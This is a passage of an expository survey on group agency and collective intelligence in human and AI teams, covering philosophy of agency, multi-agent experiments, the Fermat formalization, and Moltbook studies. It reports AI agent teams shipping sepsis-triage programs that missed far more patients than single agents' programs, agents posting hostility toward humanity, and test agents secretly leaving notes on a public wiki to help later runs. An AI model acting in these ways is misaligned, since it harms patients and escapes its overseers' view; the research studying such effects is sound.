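In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. In a company, the first might be the sales forecasts management has accepted and the second its strategy, and the company acts through its staff. List thinks suitably organized groups such as firms, courts and states really are agents. He argues that our best theories in economics and political science cannot explain what such groups do without treating them as agents, and that this provisionally justifies believing that they are.

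The word "cannot" may be too strong, because someone who had read every email in a company could perhaps explain its decisions without mentioning the company's goals. But someone who had tracked every neuron in a person's brain could do the same for the person, and in both cases, as in Bedau's traffic jam, other details would have led to much the same result. This reply is convincing for a firm that keeps its strategy when its managers change. It is much weaker for a shop whose owner decides everything, because "the shop wants to expand" then just means that the owner wants to expand it.

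By List's standard, most crowds are not agents. The pedestrians on a street, for example, have no joint beliefs or goals. Cooperation doesn't make a group an agent either. List says that when workers go on strike or villagers build something together, the individuals are still the agents, even if they share an intention. The distinction is useful because human groups can coordinate very well by sharing intentions, without being agents themselves. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who runs experiments on how individuals align their intentions.

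The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a less demanding test. He counts anything as an intentional system if treating it as one is a useful way to predict much of its behaviour. List considers such success good evidence of agency, but not what makes something an agent. If saying "the market wants lower interest rates" helps people to predict prices, Dennett's test gives some reason to take the claim seriously, but List would also ask what in the market represents the goal.

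List's conditions don't require an agent to be alive. He describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social, since a company runs on people who follow procedures, much as a robot runs on electronics. The one difference he sees is that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design and operate an AI system. A network of people and AI agents combines the two, because its members include both people and programs. Philosophers have begun to discuss such mixed groups. The University of Oxford's July 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk on whether they can be blameworthy.

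List's main reason for taking non-human agents seriously is that blaming individuals may not account for all the harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. Holding the company responsible would have helped close this gap in responsibility. List expects similar gaps with AI. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers the requirement for moral AI too demanding, and argues that liability agreements can fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold a group responsible.

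A group doesn't need to have experiences to count as intelligent or as an agent. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2016) uses a theory of consciousness based on integrated information to argue that groups probably don't have them.

### Goals in networks of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) follows Dennett in ascribing goals to a network of AI agents only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals, and uses a termite colony to illustrate both. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it may be unreasonable to say it is trying to. But the colony can build one, and ascribing that goal to the colony helps to predict much of what it does.

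Capabilities can emerge without goals. Hammond and colleagues describe three narrow programs: one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules, and one that makes new chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds, a task far beyond the ability of any one of them. But if someone had connected them for that purpose, the goal would be that person's.

One proposed example of an emergent goal is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together they might push users' political views in one direction. This could also be a side effect, like a power station warming a nearby river. If a news event pushed users' views back and they then drifted in the old direction again, that wouldn't show that the bots had a goal, because the river also warms up again after a cold night. It would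 be better evidence if someone blocked the bots' usual way of shifting opinion and the bots found another, especially if doing so reduced engagement.

Hammond and colleagues admit that this part of their report is speculative. It is the only one of their risks without a case study, because in early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The closest they came was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination. (A later section covers what networks of more capable agents have done since.)

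Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, make the ability to find another way part of their definition of agency. A system has what they call functional agency if:

- it uses information from its environment to choose actions that serve some objective;
- it represents how its actions are related to outcomes; and
- when that relationship changes, it adapts so as to do at least as well as before.

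A thermostat meets only the first condition. If someone crossed its wires so that turning on the heat cooled the room, it would keep making a cold room colder, while a person would soon notice and do something else. Above the thermostat, functional agency comes in degrees. A self-driving car has a model of how steering and braking affect its movement, and adjusts to road conditions. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and change their whole strategy. Miehling and colleagues ranked language models below people because they thought the models relied on correlations and reasoned poorly about causes. That assessment is out of date for agents that run experiments and revise their plans, but the three conditions don't depend on it.

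Their main claim is that a system can have more functional agency than any of its parts. One agent might keep records, another might test an idea, and a third might notice that the result was wrong. The group could then correct a mistake that none of them would have caught alone. They present this as a possibility that designers would have to build for, and report no experiment demonstrating it.

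Functional agency only involves freedom over means, so a network could have a lot of it while pursuing a goal that somebody else set. Miehling and colleagues think that a network can also gain freedom over goals as its agents delegate. When one agent hands part of a task to another, it sets a goal for the second agent, so the pair has a freedom over goals that neither has alone. As the chain of subgoals gets longer, the original human request constrains each new subgoal less. This is a plausible account of how a network could stray from its instructions, but it doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own. After fifty handovers, the last agent may be doing something that nobody asked for while the network as a whole pursues nothing in particular.

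### A company, a price system, Wikipedia and a network of AI agents

These criteria give different results for four systems that people often describe as collective intelligences.

| | Keeps its joint judgments consistent | Pursues a goal as a group | Changes its methods when they stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Usually, through its management | Yes | Yes |
| Price system | Partly, through trading | No | No, although traders do |
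| Wikipedia | More within articles than between them | Yes, loosely | Yes, but slowly |
| AI agents with a shared task | If something maintains a shared plan | Yes, but someone assigned it | Depends on the design |
| AI agents with separate users | No | Not by default | Only as individuals |

An established company is the clearest case of a group agent. It has people whose job is to notice when its plans conflict, and if a product fails, it can try another. This supports Hillis over Gopnik, at least on whether corporations have goals. The pay example shows how a company could pursue something none of its members wanted or intended, even if they all acted rationally.

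When frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises, people drink less coffee and farmers plant more, until supply and demand balance again. The choices of the buyers and farmers explain this whole process, even though the market seems to be aiming for balance. The market also fails the crossed-wires test. In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers who expect further rises, so the usual correction reverses and the price moves even further from balance. Individual traders may realize this and sell, but the market has no procedure for detecting that the correction has stopped working.

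Markets can still be consistent. People could bet on the three judges' case, with one bet that pays a dollar if there was a valid contract, one that pays a dollar if there was a breach, and one that pays a dollar only if there was both. Prices of two thirds, two thirds and one third of a dollar would match the judges' votes, and they are consistent as probabilities. If the third bet cost more than the first, a trader could make a certain profit by selling the third and buying the first, and such trades would remove the inconsistency. List and Pettit's theorem does not apply here because it concerns yes-or-no judgments, whereas prices are a matter of degree. Unlike a court, which must either hold the defendant liable or not, a market never has to decide anything, which is why it can be consistent without being an agent.

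Wikipedia falls between a company and a market. Its editors have written policies about neutrality and sources, and they undo vandalism on busy pages within minutes, whoever is online. When old methods fail, they can protect pages or write new rules. This is enough to make them a modest kind of group agent whose goal is to maintain an encyclopedia. But the editors settle most questions one article at a time, and two articles can contradict each other for years without anyone having to choose between them. It therefore makes more sense to ask about Wikipedia's policies than about its beliefs. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the servers, is a separate and much more ordinary group agent, with a board and a budget.

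Whether a network of AI agents is itself an agent depends largely on how somebody set it up. If a user gives a team of agents one task, and a coordinator keeps the plan and revises it when something fails, the team can meet all three conditions for functional agency. The rule for combining its judgments then matters as much as it does in a court. Suppose three agents review a program that should be released only if it is both tested and secure. One marks it as tested but not secure, another as secure but not tested, and the third as both. A coordinator that takes a majority vote on each question will release a program that two of the three reviewers would have blocked. In an open network like Moltbook, where different people's agents meet, the agents usually have no common task or plan and are closer to traders in a market.

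To test whether a network of agents has a goal of its own, a researcher could cancel its task and see whether it keeps working towards the same outcome. Some activity would continue anyway as agents answered old messages, so the researcher would also have to block their usual route to that outcome and see whether they found another. A single agent would need to be tested in the same situation. If it persisted in the same way when alone, a thousand copies of its base model would probably do the same together, and the goal would belong to the model rather than to the network.

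## Assembled teams of people and AI agents: do they outperform their members?

Whether a team outperforms its members depends on the baseline, which can be its average member, its best member, or a single agent with the same computing budget. Beating the average member is a weak result, because anyone could do that by finding the best member and ignoring the rest. The other two comparisons bear on emergence. A team that loses to its best member has gained nothing by combining its members, and if it loses to a single agent with the same budget, any advantage it seemed to have came from extra computing.

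Suppose one person answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and two others answer 60%, so the average is 70%. If they make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, the team gets 79% right, which is nine points above the average and eleven below the best member.

### Why copies gain little from voting

Now suppose that each of the three members is right 70% of the time, again independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With eleven members the figure is about 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if the members always make the same mistakes, a vote among any number of them is still right only 70% of the time.

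Agents that share a base model are close to this last case. They learned from the same text, so they tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, which again averages 70%. Copies of the model can give different answers because their output is partly random. A vote among them is nearly always right on the easier questions but almost never right on the harder ones.

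| Members | 1 | 3 | 11 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 78% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Copies of the model above | 70% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Identical errors | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A single agent could achieve even the five-point gain by answering each question eleven times and taking the majority answer, so the gain is not a benefit of teamwork. To gain more, the copies of the agent need different documents, tools or jobs.

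Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a theoretical case for teams whose members differ. They divide tasks into K kinds and compare one model that learns everything with a router that sends each task to a specialist. With N training examples, the single model's error is roughly N^(−1/D), where D measures how complicated the whole problem is. The specialists' error is roughly K × N^(−1/d), where d measures how complicated the hardest single kind is. If K is 10, D is 20 and d is 5, the specialists do worse with a million examples (0.63 against 0.50) and much better with a billion (0.16 against 0.35). The derivation assumes that the router makes no mistakes and that the single model never learns to separate the kinds. The second assumption is doubtful, because some large models already contain specialized parts and a learned router between them.

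### Collective intelligence in human groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks that needed different kinds of collaboration. Then they used factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in the groups' scores a single factor could explain. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports a figure of 43%, compared with 30–50% in tests of individuals.

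This "c-factor" suggests that some groups are better than others at most things. It doesn't follow that a group has any ability beyond its members', because a group of clever people would also be better at most things. Critics have argued that members' intelligence is the main explanation. *High-performing teams* quotes Bates and Gupta, who found that members' average IQ accounted for "around 80%" of the differences between groups. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled data on 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the c-factor and performance on separate group tasks, so the c-factor explained only about 7% of the variation in performance. Most of the pooled studies had not controlled for the intelligence of individual members. The c-factor may still measure something about how a group works together, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the original result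 suggested.

### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than its stronger member when that was the person, but worse when it was the AI. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it.

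*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to the pool. Its October 2026 estimate of the shortfall is 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap a lot, so combinations may not have got worse, but the shortfall clearly remains.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found a much better result for people who talk with a chatbot. They analyzed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Pairs with either model were more accurate than either the person or the model alone. The gap between the two models shrank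 from 32 points to about six once each had a human partner. Practice does not seem to explain the gains, since an analysis using a second round of solo questions gave similar results.

People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Their odds of being right on those questions roughly doubled, which would take someone from 50% to about 69%. Copying the AI's correct answers may therefore explain some of the improvement, but not all of it.

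An AI can help a person answer a question that it cannot answer itself, but how it does so is unclear. It might explain a concept or rule out an option. It might also fail when a researcher pastes in the question but succeed when a person asks it differently. Riedl and Rosas also discuss the possibility that the AI brings out something the person already knew. They say this is synergy by definition because the knowledge appears only in the interaction. That is consistent with their theory, but it means that synergy includes cases where a chatbot reminds someone of something they already knew.

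A harder test is whether a pair finds answers that neither partner had. If a person and an AI each have an independent 40% chance of being right, a pair that always recognized a right answer when either had one would score 64%. Only a score above that ceiling requires answers that neither had alone. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that pairs beat a rule of always trusting the more accurate partner by 4.6 points. Pairs whose human member was one standard deviation above average at working with AI also beat the ceiling, by an estimated 7 points. This is the best evidence for emergence in these pairs, but its interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5 points, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

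Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice from an AI but could not reply to it. These people gained when the AI was right, but on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. This result makes it less likely that the method finds synergy everywhere. It also suggests that conversation matters, although the two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems.

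Skill at working with AI correlated only moderately with skill at working alone (r = 0.34). People whose messages took account of what the AI knew did better when working with it, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that such messages may just be clearer instructions, whether or not the writer considered the AI's point of view.

By late 2026, both models in the main experiment were well behind the best ones. A person can add little to a model that gets nearly every question right, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the person might make things worse. Any gains would have to come from questions that are still hard for the AI.

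### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, come closest to a fair test of AI teams against a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the single agent as many steps in total as the whole team. Teams had up to four agents. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, the agents debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

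| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Work in a command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but some effects were very large. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined their findings, and the average success rate rose from 35% to 63%. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials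 and made the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could look up the recipe instantly and already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages used up steps that the team needed for planning.

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but there are clear exceptions. On the financial tasks, OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5% of the time alone and 79% with a coordinator. Teams gained almost nothing on command-line work, even though a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to matter more. The full statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out cases, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates.

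The budgets were also not quite equal. By the reported figures, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one agent for the same performance. This makes the teams' losses more striking and their gains slightly less so. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The best number of agents for quality could be different.

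The financial result still shows an advantage of organization, because the team and the single agent ran on the same models. But this is the ordinary benefit of dividing work that splits easily into parts, so a manager could have predicted it.

### One model that argues with itself

Comparing one agent with several assumes that one agent is a single voice. This is less clear for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined how two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, worked through 8,262 problems. They used another AI model to detect signs of conversation in the chains of thought. The share containing questions followed by answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for a comparable model without the same training, after adjusting for length.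 Changes of perspective and attempts to reconcile opposing views were also more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought.

They then tested whether these habits help in the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that becomes active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

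In another experiment, they trained a small model on the same game. Although they rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, it began to question itself and consider alternatives. Halfway through training, its reasoning had developed two distinct styles, and it was referring to itself as "we". Models trained first on written dialogues improved faster than models trained first on monologues with the same correct answers. One small model trained on dialogues reached about 40% accuracy, while its monologue version levelled off around 18%. In the other model tested, ordinary training eventually caught up.

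A simpler explanation is that a word like "Oh!" makes the model stop and check its work, as a person thinking alone might. Strengthening the feature did increase checking and backtracking. In the statistical analysis, such habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, but other, unmeasured habits may also have contributed. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

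When one model reasons from several perspectives, each perspective can draw on everything the others have produced. Agents in a team usually see only each other's messages, which leave things out. A capable reasoning model may therefore already get some of the benefits of debate without having to pass messages, which could be one reason why teams of good models often improve so little on a single model.

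### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s and filled in every step so that a computer could check it. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, including proofs of about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formal checking can now do.

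The first attempts failed. Agents made early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating well. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated each other's work. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University lab that keeps every statement in one tree. Fermat's theorem is at the top, and each statement sits above the ones its proof relies on. An agent can take any open statement and prove it from those below, without knowing who will prove the lower statements or how. When the last open statement was proved, the theorem at the top followed within seconds.

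This is a very pure division of labour. The logic of the tree guarantees that the whole is correct if every part is, so combining the agents' results required no further judgment.

Some features of the Fermat project look more like emergence. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments, such as which part to finish soon. The agents worked out thousands of intermediate statements and checked one another's. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last day. Another agent found it was false by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Miehling and colleagues had imagined a team that corrects a mistake its members would have missed alone, and this is at least close to a real example. It also shows that copies of one model can be useful to each other when they do different work. But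 the first agent might have found the error by checking again, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may not be typical. Lean would also have rejected any proof of a false lemma, so the check saved effort but wasn't needed for the final proof to be correct.

The tree, as a summary of the project, is good evidence for the unity claim. Someone who knew which statements were open could predict what the agents would work on next without knowing what each one was thinking. The agents' own timetable was much less reliable. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major part of the proof would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

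Nobody has reported giving the same budget, about six billion tokens of output, to one agent. If fifty agents worked throughout, one agent at the same speed would have needed about a year and a half. The team was certainly faster, but nobody knows whether one agent with access to the same tree could have finished. The failed attempts suggest that organization mattered a lot, though Prove2Me also sped up checking and made old results easier to find. "Division of labour" describes most of this better than "emergence". People chose the goal, could have stopped the project at any time, and had built the tree that held it together.

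### Teams that act less safely than their members

A team can also behave worse than its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers who could not message each other. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

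The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose which to put first.

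Teams built programs that missed more cases than single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five points or less for the other two. This pattern did not hold in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to trade off views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

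Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to fix it when they did notice. On average across models, a single agent's program caught 24 points more cases than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the analysis controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The AI model that labelled these behaviors was given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

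This is a fairly clear case of weak emergence. The team's choice follows from what its members do, but testing one agent would not have predicted it. The choice isn't evidence that the team had a goal of its own. The programmers mostly kept to the jobs the manager had given them, which is usually what people want from an agent, and nobody was assigned to make the whole program safe.

On the sepsis task, many obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them. That programmer ran on the same model as the other seven and differed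 only in being assigned the whole system and having permission to change any file. In the news task, this remedy closed most of the gap for every model but one. A similar arrangement worked for teams that wrote consulting proposals, at least with the older model that had shown the clearest gap there. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models might respond differently.

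## Collective behaviour that nobody planned

People gave the teams in the last section their task, and usually some of their organization too. Groups of AI agents can also develop shared habits when nobody gives them a group task. The clearest laboratory example comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024).

### Agreeing on a letter

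In one experiment, 24 agents, all running on the same model, played a naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each of them chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 points if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds. Each agent's instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a group.

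With three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter within about 15 rounds. The oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

This supports a modest version of the unity claim, since anyone who knows the winning letter can predict what every member will choose next. It doesn't support the goal claim, because each agent was only trying to match its next partner. Flint Ashery and her co-authors also added agents that always chose a different letter, and the rest of the group switched once these agents made up a large enough share. That share ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Someone could therefore sometimes have changed the convention by adding a few such agents, even though nobody had chosen it.

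Groups also settled on some letters more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, groups of agents running on Llama 3.1 settled on M more often than on Q, although the agents had no clear preference at first. They chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round and 48.7% in the second. The difference first appeared in the third round, when the chance of choosing M was 56% over all the likely histories. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched, and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. After the third round, agents met M more often, which made them more likely to choose it.

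Individual agents lack this bias only when they have no history. Giving a single agent two made-up rounds of play would have revealed the bias without assembling a group.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how each of four models responds to every possible memory, then used the records to simulate groups of any size choosing between two words. Single agents had nearly the same preferences on all four models, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

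Larger groups were also easier to predict. As groups running on GPT-4o grew, the share that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 100%. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could predict the winner from equations that track only the share of agents with each memory. These equations are a coarse-graining, close to the kind of shortcut that Bedau's strict definition of weak emergence rules out. A result can therefore be quite predictable even if it surprises everyone who tests agents one at a time.

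Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the agents were repeating their training data. They described the naming game to 14 models and found that most recognized it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The original team answers in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) that every model they asked interpreted the game as having only one partner. If agents had stuck with their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

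The reply is convincing about the bias, since no textbook states that M beats Q, but less so about the agreement itself. Much of the agreement comes from agents copying a partner after a mismatch, a habit they probably learned from human writing. This makes the conventions a case of what Krakauer and colleagues call knowledge-in emergence, even though nobody had written down which letter would win.

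### A social network of agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a much less controlled case. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but its members are agents running on OpenClaw. Within weeks it reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each.

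For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the platform's first eight months. Only about 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

Some of Moltbook's statistics look much like those of human platforms. A few posts attract an enormous number of comments and most attract hardly any. A ten-hour-old post receives comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. Votes are the main exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out several explanations for this difference, including more downvotes in large discussions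 and the author's standing.

These regularities don't necessarily reflect social interaction. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined the first three and a half days and found that about three steps separated the average pair of agents, slightly fewer than on Facebook in the early 2010s. But he points out that many non-social networks have similarly short paths. He also found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and that 34% of messages were exact duplicates. When one agent had replied to another, the other had ever replied back in only about 20% of cases. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, put this figure at 3.3% over the first 40 days, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

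In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether the agents had any lasting effect on one another. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, using software that scores how similar texts are in meaning. On average, the agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day. Votes made no difference either, as agents shifted towards their highest-scoring kind of post no more than they did when the scores were shuffled. The most influential accounts changed from day to day.

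These averages could miss narrower kinds of influence, such as an agent picking up one useful fact, but they are strong evidence that the population was not learning together. Moltbook therefore gives little support to the unity claim. A few simple laws describe how activity and attention are spread across the site, but its members barely affect each other.

The evidence for the capability claim is even weaker. In *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' agents posed as ordinary members of Moltbook and posted 2,158 very hard exam questions. The discussions answered 0.14% of them correctly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often run Moltbook's agents, got 7.0% and 15.7% right on their own. Most of the gap arose because 98.4% of the questions received no comments. On the 35 questions with comments, the discussions got three right, while the two models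 alone got five and seven.

Easier tasks had the same problem. The researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Only ten drew a reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. They also started 50 threads in which agents only had to post the next number in a sequence. Other agents ignored 35 of these, and just six of the 17 replies continued the count.

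So the agents could often combine information but rarely did. The test may understate how often they did, because its questions drew unusually few comments. By De Marzo and colleagues' counts, about 44% of all posts received at least one. Nobody had asked Moltbook's agents to solve exam questions, and a crowd of people might ignore such questions too. But the test shows that putting a huge number of capable agents in one place is not enough to make them a capable group.

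### Who was posting?

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring war on humanity. If people were behind these posts, they are weak evidence of what agents do on their own.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A score of 0 means perfectly regular posting. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

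By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. But 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, and Li didn't know the true status of any account. The threshold for autonomy is probably also too strict. An agent that wakes every four hours doesn't have to post each time. If it posts at random on one waking in five, its score will be about 0.89, and it would have to post on more than three wakings in four to score below 0.5. Scores above 1 are harder to explain this way, though an agent could get one if its owner turns the laptop off at night.

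Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a new login. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall, which he takes as a sign that people were operating them. But he also reports that the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart. His explanation for this rise, that regular accounts could resume before their human operators returned, conflicts with his explanation for the first six hours.

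His most quotable finding, that none of six famous themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, is weaker evidence than it sounds. He could classify the timing of only four of the first posters, and if 15% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random would include none about half the time. The better evidence is that most of the themes became much rarer after the shutdown. Posts hostile to humanity, for example, fell to about a seventh of their previous share.

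*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a very different estimate, that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. This estimate relies on posting patterns and profile disclosures, so it could easily be too low. Nobody knows the true figure, which also depends on what counts as steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an owner writes files setting an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules before it posts anything. An agent that never hears from its owner again may therefore still reflect the owner's choices, including their sense of humour.

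The platform had even more influence than the owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how agents regularly fetched and followed a checklist from Moltbook's server. The researchers used archived copies to date six changes to the platform's instructions. New limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. When the platform redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved.

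The control claim is therefore true of Moltbook only in the sense that nobody planned what the agents would say together. The people who ran the site could still redirect much of the population by editing a file. On the goal claim, none of these studies found signs that the network had a goal of its own.

### Copying whatever is in view

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a small public wiki. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, but its notes stayed on the wiki, where they could help later agents with the same test.

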